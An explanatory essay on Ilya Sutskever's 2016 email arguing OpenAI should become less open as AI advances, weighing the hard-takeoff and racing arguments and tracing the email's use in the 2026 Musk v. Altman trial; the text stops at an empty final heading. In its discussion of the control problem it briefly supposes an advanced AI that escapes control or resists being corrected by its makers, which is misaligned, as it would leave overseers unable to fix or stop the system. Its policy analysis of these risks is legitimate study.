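# Ilya Sutskever's 2016 email on why OpenAI should become less open

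## What did Sutskever write, and what was he replying to?

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, research director of the AI lab OpenAI, sent a two-paragraph email to his fellow co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. OpenAI was three weeks old, and its founders had been telling interviewers that they would give their technology away. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the technology, which left the lab free to keep its research private. Musk sent a one-word reply agreeing. The exchange stayed private until March 2024, when OpenAI published it in response to a lawsuit by Musk, and it became an exhibit when that case went to trial in 2026.

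### The lab and its kinds of openness

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, with no need to earn a financial return. Its co-chairs were Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Brockman, the chief technology officer, came from the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, came from Google.

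Google was also a major reason for founding the lab. It had bought DeepMind, a London AI company led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014, and Musk in particular feared what would happen if that group alone reached advanced AI. In May 2015, Altman had suggested to him that if nobody could stop the technology, someone other than Google should build it first. Musk's early idea for a name was "Freemind". According to the exhibits collected in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he wanted a name that conveyed "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

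All of them hoped or feared that someone would build what is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Sutskever's email says only "AI", but he must have meant something like AGI, because programs that recognised images and speech already existed in 2016 and nobody would have spoken of "getting closer" to building those.

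A lab can be open in several ways, and much of the later quarrel over the email comes from people conflating them. Open source strictly means releasing a system's code for anyone to use and change, but in the OpenAI dispute people often use the phrase for any free release of the technology. A working model needs both code and parameters (or "weights"), the numbers set during training. Open weights means publishing those numbers so that anyone can run the model, with or without its training data and code. Open science means publishing methods and findings, with or without code or models.

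Access to products is a separate kind of openness, in which a company can let anyone use its system through a website while keeping the code, weights and methods to itself. The loosest kind is shared benefit, where people gain from what the AI makes possible even if they never use it, for instance because a medicine gets cheaper. None of these kinds guarantees the others. For example, a sufficiently detailed paper can let a rich competitor rebuild a system even if its inventors released no code.

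### What the founders had said about sharing

The founders' private plans never committed them to releasing everything. On 24 June 2015, Altman sent Musk a five-point proposal for the lab. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology entrepreneurs Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also expected an "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

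Over the autumn Altman twice proposed a safeguard against dangerous releases. In October, in an email that The Verge lists among the exhibits, he suggested a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first members, as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. On 20 November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board of directors to consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. OpenAI (2024) published that email and Musk's reply in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk objected to the proposed tie to Y Combinator and to the mix of salary and stock, but not to the consent rule.

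The public announcement was more supportive of sharing, though its wording still allowed OpenAI to keep some work private. OpenAI "strongly encouraged" its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and promised to share any patents with the world. It did not require them to publish or promise to release every system it built. It also did not mention a safety exception.

Altman dropped the qualifications when he and Musk spoke to the journalist Steven Levy for an interview that appeared the same day. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone" rather than by Google alone. He added, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." When Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil, Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit.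 Altman answered that many AIs controlled by many people would keep the occasional bad actor in check, whereas nothing would counteract a single dominant AI if it went wrong.

Readers believed the promise. The blogger pbokelly (2015) reposted the opening of Levy's article, *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*, in which Levy wrote that the venture "vows to make its results public and its patents royalty-free". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who also wrote about AI risk, quoted the interview at length on 17 December in *Should AI Be Open?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He argued that releasing AI freely would let the world's most careless developer set the pace.

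By the end of December, Altman had proposed to Musk that OpenAI release most things and hold back the dangerous ones, but he had told Levy something different. People outside the lab could see only the interviews and the announcement.

### The chain of 2 January 2016

Hassabis was one of those outsiders. In an email to Musk with the subject line "congrats on the falcon 9", he sent new year's greetings and praised SpaceX, which had just landed a rocket after a launch. He then wrote that he had seen interviews in which Musk, Altman and others were "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI", and that he presumed Musk realised this would not magically solve the safety problem. He said there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous and in fact may increase the risk to the world". He linked Alexander's essay for some of the more obvious points, mentioned other important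 considerations without naming them, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

Hassabis ran the lab that OpenAI had set out to counterbalance, so he had an interest in talking its founders out of their most attractive promise. That is a reason to read him with some care, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is right. Alexander had made the same argument in public without any such stake, and Sutskever's reply addressed only the argument.

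The fullest version of the email chain comes from the trial record. Internal Tech Emails (2026) reprinted it in *Steve Jobs and hiring*, with Hassabis's name visible. OpenAI had masked the name when it first released the exchange in 2024, as a copy saved at the time by the GitHub user sdan (2024) shows. For two years, the public could read the warning but couldn't be certain that it came from the head of DeepMind. The messages' original timestamps use different time zones, some of them unstated, so the list below gives them all in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

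| UTC | Message | Stamp on the email | Time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:12 | Hassabis writes to Musk | 10:12 AM CST | Stated |
| 16:18 | Musk forwards it to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman | 8:18 AM | Inferred: Pacific |
| 17:06 | Sutskever replies to Musk, Altman and Brockman | 11:06 AM in the trial copy, 9:06 AM in the 2024 version | Inferred: Central and Pacific |
| 17:11 | Musk answers "Yup", copying Altman and Brockman | 17:11, offset zero | Stated |

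The inferences are fairly safe. Musk's 8:18 must be Pacific time, because in any mainland American zone further east it would be earlier than Hassabis's message. The two timestamps on Sutskever's reply differ by two hours, the gap between Pacific and Central time, and both convert to 17:06.

Sutskever therefore wrote no more than 48 minutes after Musk forwarded the message, and Musk answered about five minutes after that. The email was a quick note among colleagues on a Saturday morning, and it reads like one. In the trial copy, Sutskever types "opensorucing", a typo that doesn't appear in the copy sdan saved. It would be a mistake to read the note as closely as a contract, although people have since relied on nearly every phrase in it.

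### The email, sentence by sentence

Sutskever's first paragraph begins, "The article is concerned with a hard takeoff scenario". The article is Alexander's essay, and a hard takeoff is a jump from modest to far superhuman AI so fast that there is little time to test or react. Sutskever then lays out the argument. If a hard takeoff occurs and safety makes an AI harder to build, then releasing all of OpenAI's work would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware", who could skip the safety work and build an AI that would take off.

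Sutskever's summary is accurate but a little slanted. The villain in Slate Star Codex is "Dr. Amoral", who may mean no harm and just want to finish first without spending years on tests. "Unscrupulous" suggests someone worse. Sutskever also puts more stress on hardware. Alexander mentions his villain's supercomputer only in passing, while Sutskever makes an overwhelming quantity of computing power part of the description. This narrows down who the danger could be, because very few organisations in 2016, Google among them, owned hardware on that scale.

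Sutskever did not say in this paragraph that he expected a hard takeoff or that he thought Alexander was right. Some reposts obscure this by leaving out the opening words about the article. Willison (2024), a software developer who quoted the email on his blog the day after OpenAI released it, began at "If a hard takeoff occurs", so the sentence reads as Sutskever's own theory of how AI will go wrong. Sutskever may well have held that theory, but the email shows only that he took it seriously enough to move straight on to what OpenAI should do.

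Sutskever's own view starts in the second paragraph, where he wrote that as OpenAI gets closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He was describing a partial change that would come later. He tied it to how close AI was and did not repeat the two conditions from the first paragraph. He probably meant the second paragraph to follow from the first, but he did not say so. Taken alone, the quoted sentence would allow secrecy near AGI even if takeoff turned out to be slow.

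Sutskever next interpreted the lab's name. "Open", he wrote, means that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI after its built". This is shared benefit, the loosest of the kinds of openness described earlier, and it applies only once the AI exists. He concluded that "it's totally OK to not share the science". His answer went further than Hassabis's complaint about open-sourcing required, because the science includes papers and methods as well as code. Withholding it makes some sense if the worry is someone with enormous hardware, who could do a great deal with a good paper. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement three weeks earlier, which had encouraged researchers to publish. Altman had also told Levy that everything would be available to everyone, and nobody who read that could have guessed that "open" meant only shared benefit.

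Sutskever ended the email with a parenthesis saying that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the "short and possibly medium term". The only reason he gave for sharing anywhere in the email was "for recruitment purposes". Hiring was a major concern for the founders. While drafting the announcement in December, Musk had told Altman that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent", and on launch day Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the new staff. People dispute whether the parenthesis shows that OpenAI's early openness was a hiring tactic. Sutskever did not mention Altman's claim to Levy that many AIs would keep a bad one in check, although it was the obvious reply to Hassabis's request for counter-arguments.

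Musk replied "Yup" without saying which sentence he was agreeing with. The email chain contains no reply from Altman or Brockman and no answer to Hassabis.

Sutskever foresaw a large change but left most of the practical questions about it open. He set no threshold for "closer", which could mean a result on some test, a number of years or a feeling among the researchers, so people who fully agreed with the email could still disagree about whether the time had come. He also did not say who would decide. Altman had proposed a Safety Board for that role in October and the directors in November, but Sutskever mentioned neither.

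The most serious gap is in the definition of "open". If the public gives up access to the science in return for its fruits, it needs some idea of what those fruits are and how they will reach it, and Sutskever described no mechanism. When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in its post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, it pointed to the free version of its product, which hundreds of millions of people were using, and to projects such as one to preserve the Icelandic language. Those are real benefits, but the company sets the terms of access and can change them. Nothing Sutskever wrote in 2016 rules out either this arrangement or paying everyone a share of the profits as the meaning of "everyone should benefit".

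## Is it a good argument for sharing less as AI advances?

Sutskever's argument supports a narrower policy than the one he proposed. A lab close to building a dangerous system has good reason to keep the design from careless rivals, provided it spends the time it gains on safety. But this doesn't justify withholding safety methods or hiding how capable the system is. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 also suggests that secrecy gains a lab only a few months, as far as outsiders can measure.

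### The premises

Spelled out, with one assumption that Sutskever left unstated, the argument has four premises:

1. AI may go through a hard takeoff, too fast for people to test or react.
2. A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. Publishing everything hands the method to someone careless who has enough hardware to use it.
4. Missing knowledge is what holds that person back.

If all four premises are true, publishing shortly before a takeoff could let the careless builder finish first, and nobody would have time to correct the mistake. The second is the least controversial, since a developer who skips testing will finish sooner than an equally able one who tests. The fourth is unstated and easy to overlook. A published paper changes little if the careless builder lacks chips or skilled staff, and secrecy only delays a builder who can work out the method alone.

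For withholding a method to make the world safer, the lab must also use the delay to make its own system safe. Sutskever took that for granted, which was natural in a note to his co-founders, but outsiders have no reason to assume it.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex gives the reasons behind the first two premises. It opens with a parable set in the 1920s, in which some people worry that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. To prevent this, they invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts and post the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed. Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were likewise accepting a catastrophe to avoid a monopoly.

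Alexander then described a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral skips the tests and so wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped the race would be unfair because the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. Publishing would remove that advantage, because Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's work and run it while Dr. Good was still testing.

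Alexander's argument for a hard takeoff relied mainly on evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He inferred that once researchers have the basic principles, reaching superhuman AI might be mostly a matter of making the system bigger. This is weak evidence about how fast a machine's intelligence would grow, because much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons came from culture building up over generations.

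His other concern was the control problem, which is how to build an AI that does what its designers intend. Alexander pointed out that Google Maps, after years of refinement, still occasionally suggested driving off a cliff. Google can fix such errors, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being corrected. Researchers would therefore have to test it while it was still weak, and after a fast takeoff they would have little reason to be confident that the results still held.

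Alexander conceded that OpenAI's model "makes the most sense" if AI improves slowly and people can control it easily. Many developers would then have roughly equal systems, the main question would be who controls them, and openness would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. His argument against openness assumed that AI was likely enough to improve quickly or be hard to control, and that the results would be bad enough, to outweigh this benefit.

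### What a lead is for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the argument more carefully in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He knew of no earlier academic paper on the question. He thanks Hassabis, among others, for comments, so the paper is not entirely independent of the thinking that prompted Sutskever's email.

Bostrom expected openness to do more good than harm in the near term. He worried about the last stage before superhuman AI, and about lead time, the number of months the leader is ahead of the next developer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. The leader can then no longer pause to finish its safety work without giving up first place, or accept a safe system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

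The size of a developer's lead determines whether it can do safety work and still launch first. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months after the rest of the AI is finished; the other figures here are illustrative. A developer twelve months ahead can do the work and launch six months before a rival that skips it. With a lead of one month, it would launch five months after that rival. If publication cut a lab's lead from twelve months to one, the lab could no longer do the safety work without falling behind, even though its intentions had not changed.

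A launch without safeguards also becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. Suppose each rival independently has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to launch without them. With two rivals, the chance that at least one is willing is 19%. With ten it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%.

This reasoning is awkward for OpenAI because publishing is only one way to make a race closer. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* points out that DeepMind once had a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check its work. OpenAI shortened that lead by becoming a credible competitor. If close races are the danger, founding the lab was a step in the wrong direction, and becoming secretive later would not have given DeepMind its lead back. The founders would have answered that they did not trust DeepMind with a lead, but then the dispute is over who counts as Dr. Good.

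Bostrom also considered the policy Sutskever had proposed, in which a lab starts open and closes later. He saw real merit in it, because findings released many years before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. But if a lab can later stop being open, its early openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom valued such promises partly for safety, since rivals who expect a share have less reason to rush. Sutskever planned the reversal in private, so outsiders may have spent years believing OpenAI had made a commitment that it had not.

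Bostrom's most useful correction is to distinguish between the things a lab can be open about. He thought that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a lab's goals and governance. Sutskever wrote only of "the science", which includes methods for controlling an AI as well as methods for making it more powerful. A careless rival with a good control method is less dangerous than one without it, so the email's own reasoning supports publishing control methods. A lab could at least try to separate the two kinds of research, though this can be hard in practice.

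### Monopoly, hardware and scrutiny

Musk and Altman had defended openness in 2015 as protection against a single dominant AI. Bostrom agreed that openness makes monopoly less likely. He called this side of the issue the political problem, meaning how to get the people AI empowers to use it for the common good.

He was less impressed by Altman's idea that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. AIs built from the same published design might all share a flaw, and nothing guarantees that a group of AIs would act in human interests. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species. Alexander replied that a hard takeoff would leave too little time for many people to get useful AIs.

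These replies are strong arguments against the hope that many AIs will restrain a faulty one, but they answer the fear of monopoly much less well. Alexander expected governments to break up any company that grew too powerful, and he thought even rule by Google preferable to extinction. Readers who expect researchers to solve the control problem will not be much reassured, because monopoly is then the main remaining danger and secrecy makes it worse.

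People can also disagree because they value different things. Openness probably speeds up AI development a little, and almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. Bostrom observed that someone who gives strong priority to people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI sooner, while someone who counts future generations equally should care more about avoiding extinction.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, disputed the premise of a hard takeoff. He expected the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have. The institution that built it would already be using those resources fairly efficiently, so a sudden large gain in either hardware or efficiency would be difficult. The system would also need knowledge that it could get only by interacting with the world, which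 takes time.

Hibbard and Sutskever both started from a builder with enormous amounts of hardware and reached opposite conclusions. Sutskever assumed the builder lacked only the method, while Hibbard assumed the builder would be too conspicuous to hide, so governments could step in if the public demanded it. Hibbard granted that open source might help Dr. Amoral, so his proposal depends on governments being willing to act, and in 2016 he was still campaigning for the public support that was supposed to push them. Hibbard's inference about takeoff is also weak, because the first system to work is seldom the most efficient.

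His better point was to ask, "how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" He noted that trade secrecy had let Volkswagen misrepresent what its emissions software did.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, developed this worry in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He predicted that the first company to build AGI would keep it secret for months while using it to automate its own research. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman system that these people wrongly believed to be safe. If the system was in fact safe, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

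Kokotajlo once accepted the racing argument, but he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever the leader published, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway. He wrote that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

But he did not want labs to release everything. Under his compromise, a company would publish what its best internal models can do and its "safety case", its argument that it is not endangering the public. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access for testing, while keeping the weights away from terrorists.

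Much of this is compatible with the email, although Sutskever's rule does not require it. A lab could keep its training methods private and still let outsiders test its models and criticise its safety case. Bostrom had similarly suggested that people deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less feedback on it. Outside scrutiny is therefore most valuable in the later stages of AI development, when Sutskever expected OpenAI to share least.

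### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he made with Claude, the company's AI model. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

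The period leading up to the proof was nothing like Alexander's January. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the last six months. In May, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. Public models had been improving for years before that. An expert also steered the final step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts.

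This counts against the takeoff Alexander pictured. People had years to study and test systems that were smarter than a cow but couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. His argument also treated intelligence as a single scale, so anything able to prove the hypothesis would be far beyond us at everything else. Williams suggests that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

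Gradual progress so far does not rule out a sudden jump later. Some people expect a hard takeoff to begin only when AI does most AI research. Six months is also very little time to go from a fairly well-known conjecture to the most famous one of all, and close observers did not expect it. Skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

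Outsiders also see only what companies show them. In his AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo guessed that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. So the first premise has not been refuted as a claim about what AI might do next.

### Does secrecy keep a lead?

Secrecy helps only if it preserves a lead long enough to use. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that open models would fall further behind because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …*, a 2025 essay that criticised AI forecasters for leaving out open models, quoted his forecast and said it was not holding up well.

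Newer figures support that verdict. For each major open-weight release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

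How far open models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cyber skills. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may overstate open models' abilities.

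Most of these leads are too short for Bostrom's six months of safety work, and a developer can be less far behind than its published weights suggest. Moonshot was running Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps by 24 October, less than eight weeks after Anthropic released the model that K3.1 Pro matched. There are two reasons for caution. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. And nobody knows how small the gap would be if the leaders had published everything, so secrecy may account for most of their lead.

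Even a short lead could matter a lot in a hard takeoff. Replying to the essay on open models, Kokotajlo argued that a developer a year behind during an "intelligence explosion" would be irrelevant. This advantage helps the front-runner once the takeoff has begun, but the safety work has to be done before then, while the lab is still moving at ordinary speed. A three-month lead therefore adds only three months for safety work, unless AI speeds up that work too.

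Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a further problem for the email's argument because it lets a rival learn from a lab that publishes nothing. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, and found distillation in mainstream industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

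A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot copy a leading model's full abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. So it is more useful for catching up with the leading developers than for overtaking them.

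Still, the email's central distinction, between sharing the benefits of AI and sharing the science, is hard to maintain when the benefit is a model that answers anyone's questions, because a rival could train its own model on those answers. A lab can restrict access or forbid such training in its terms of use, but restricting access means sharing less of the benefit.

The Reuters findings also bear on the fourth premise, Sutskever's worry about someone with overwhelming hardware who lacked knowledge. The Chinese developers in the report have plenty of knowledge but are short of computing power, partly because of American limits on chip sales. Distillation appeals to them because an answer that took a lot of computing power to produce can be reused many times. A shortage of chips holds developers like these back more than unpublished papers do. The premise better fits a rival that already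 has the chips, such as another very large technology company, though such a company can also hire people who know the methods.

Moonshot has tried a course between releasing everything and withholding the model. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's hacking ability unusually frank for a product launch.

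This resembles Altman's private proposal of 2015 to hold back only what was dangerous. But the reduction is modest. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test, so the trimmed model is still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also try to train the missing skill back in. And removing one kind of data deals with misuse by people, but would do little about the danger in Alexander's essay, an AI that nobody could control.

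## How did the email become public, and what did it show in court?

OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to rebut Musk's claim that the founders had agreed to open-source their technology. The email is good evidence that Musk privately accepted in January 2016 that OpenAI would share less later. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI had promised its donors and the public. The 2026 trial ended without a decision on that question.

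### What Musk said the founders had agreed

On 29 February 2024, Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court in San Francisco. According to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), he, Altman and Brockman made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity. It would also be open source, "balancing only countervailing safety considerations", and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons. Musk dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 without publishing the design. He believed OpenAI kept the design secret mainly for commercial reasons.

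In October, Fortune (2024) noted that Musk had failed to produce a signed contract of that name and relied instead on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created the nonprofit. OpenAI filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before the public announcement. Under the certificate, whatever the lab developed was meant to benefit everyone, and OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

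This commitment was more formal than anything Altman told Levy, but it was loose. "Seek to" means only to try, and "when applicable" leaves open who decides and on what grounds. The clause mentions neither safety nor trade secrets, so Musk needed other evidence for his stricter rule that only safety could justify keeping work private.

Musk cited Altman's June 2015 proposal, which he had accepted in full. To describe the agreement, he quoted Altman's lines about the lab's mission and who would own the technology. He attached Altman's email as an exhibit but did not quote the line in which Altman said he expected the founders to keep discussing which work to open-source.

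### The post of 5 March 2024

OpenAI replied five days later with a blog post that said "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" and offered Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as proof. Sutskever was one of the five listed authors, along with Altman and Brockman. Less than four months earlier, he had voted to remove Altman as chief executive. His name on the post suggests he accepted this use of his words, although he still worked for the company Musk was suing.

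The main text of the post quoted only the middle of the email. The quotation ran from the line about becoming less open to "share the science", and ended with an ellipsis. It omitted the first paragraph, about a hard takeoff, and the closing parenthesis about recruitment. OpenAI reproduced the full email separately.

Omitting the recruitment remark spared OpenAI some embarrassment. Without the first paragraph, readers also couldn't see that Sutskever had started from a safety argument. This matters to the legal dispute because Musk's own version of the agreement allowed secrecy for safety. Musk's "Yup" may have meant only that OpenAI should share less because a careless rival might misuse the work, which would fit the exception he later described in court. His reply contradicts his complaint only if he was also accepting Sutskever's broader view that OpenAI need not share its science as long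 as everyone benefits from the result, and one word isn't enough to tell whether he was.

Musk also made his position harder to defend by alleging that GPT-4 was already an AGI, partly because Microsoft researchers had called it an early and incomplete version of one. He needed this claim because OpenAI's licence to Microsoft, its largest investor, did not cover AGI. But if GPT-4 was an AGI, OpenAI had reached the stage at which Sutskever had told him it would make sense to share less.

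In court that month, OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", as Fortune (2024) reported. The state court never ruled on the alleged agreement, because Musk withdrew the case in June.

### What OpenAI told outsiders

Musk sued again on 5 August 2024, this time in federal court, and added claims including fraud, racketeering and false advertising. More of the founders' correspondence came out in November through his filings, and in December OpenAI published another batch in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. That batch included Altman's plan for the directors to approve any dangerous release, so Sutskever was not the first founder to tell Musk that OpenAI might withhold something. Sutskever's email went further than Altman's plan because it covered the science in general, not only dangerous technology.

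OpenAI was much firmer with the authorities than it had been in private. In 2016 it applied to the US Internal Revenue Service for recognition as a charity, and it later gave the application to reporters. Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes OpenAI's statement that regularly sharing its research with the public "is central to the mission of OpenAI". The lab said it would release its software under open source licences and make its research freely available "on a nondiscriminatory basis", but would keep ownership of its intellectual property.

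Sutskever wrote his email on January 2, 2016, so OpenAI almost certainly submitted this application afterwards. OpenAI was probably honest in it about its plans for the next few years, since Sutskever also wanted to share everything for the time being. But the passages the Associated Press published contain no hint that Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, expected the lab to share less later.

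Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the agency that a charity may change its plans after the IRS has reviewed them, as long as it reports the changes in its annual tax returns. He was talking about OpenAI's corporate structure, which the founders may not have foreseen in 2016. The same argument is a weaker defence of OpenAI becoming less open, because Sutskever had already described that change to his co-founders in 2016 and Musk had agreed.

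The email helps OpenAI against Musk but may hurt it with everyone else. Musk, a donor, replied "Yup" to it, so he could hardly complain of being misled about future secrecy. Other donors had only the announcement, the interviews and the public filings to go on, and a private exchange among four founders could not change what those had led them to expect.

### "Yup" on the witness stand

The case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had thrown out some of Musk's claims the year before. The main questions left for the jury were whether Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves at Musk's expense. Breaching a charitable trust roughly means using a donor's money for something other than the specific charitable purpose it was given for. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with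 the breach. Open source now mattered as part of the purpose Musk said he had funded.

Musk testified that he had given OpenAI his money, time and reputation because of its nonprofit and open-source mission, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a daily log from the courthouse. When a lawyer pressed him on how much money he had given, he added that he had also come up with the name, "which means open source". Robertson (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the judge told Musk to answer the question. Musk then put the figure at $38 million.

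Sutskever had defined "open" differently. Musk may well have had open source in mind when he chose the name. But his 2016 email, in which he did not object to Sutskever's definition, is better evidence of what he accepted at the time than testimony he gave ten years later in a suit for damages.

William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Musk about the email on 30 April. The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, described it as one of several exchanges in which Musk "appeared okay with discussing" what OpenAI would and wouldn't make open source. OpenAI read the email more strongly, as showing that Musk had understood the mission not to require open-sourcing AGI. The Verge's reading is safer because Musk's reply was so short, but it slightly understates the email, since Sutskever was stating a conclusion and Musk agreed with it.

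Savitt then asked whether xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, had made the advanced versions of its Grok model open source. "No, but it will," Musk said. The exchange made Musk look inconsistent, but it is weak evidence about 2016, because people sometimes break rules they sincerely want others to follow. Musk's promise to open the models later also reversed Sutskever's plan, which was to share early and close later. On the same day, Musk conceded that xAI had partly relied on distilling OpenAI's models to train Grok, so he had benefited from OpenAI's work even after it stopped publishing its designs.

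When OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman whether the lab had open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there, he answered "No", according to KTVU. That answer is wrong if the question covered all software, because OpenAI released Gym, a free toolkit for testing learning algorithms, in April 2016. Musk, by contrast, had alleged that OpenAI's early research gave the public free access to designs, models and code. Brockman also testified that when Musk left in 2018 to build AGI at Tesla, Musk said the work had to be done in secret because shareholders wouldn't like it. Brockman is a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion, so his account of this private conversation is not neutral, but it fits with how Musk later ran xAI.

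Jurors could hear that Musk had agreed to less openness, but they did not get to consider whether the email's reason for it, the risk of a hard takeoff, was sound. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial. After Musk testified that the worst case was "that AI kills everyone", she told him not to make such statements again.

Sutskever testified on 11 May. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes his testimony about Altman, whom he had accused to the board of a "consistent pattern of lying". It is unclear whether either side asked him what he had meant by the January 2016 email, though only he could have told the jury whether he was proposing a safety exception or a general right to keep the science private.

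### Closing arguments

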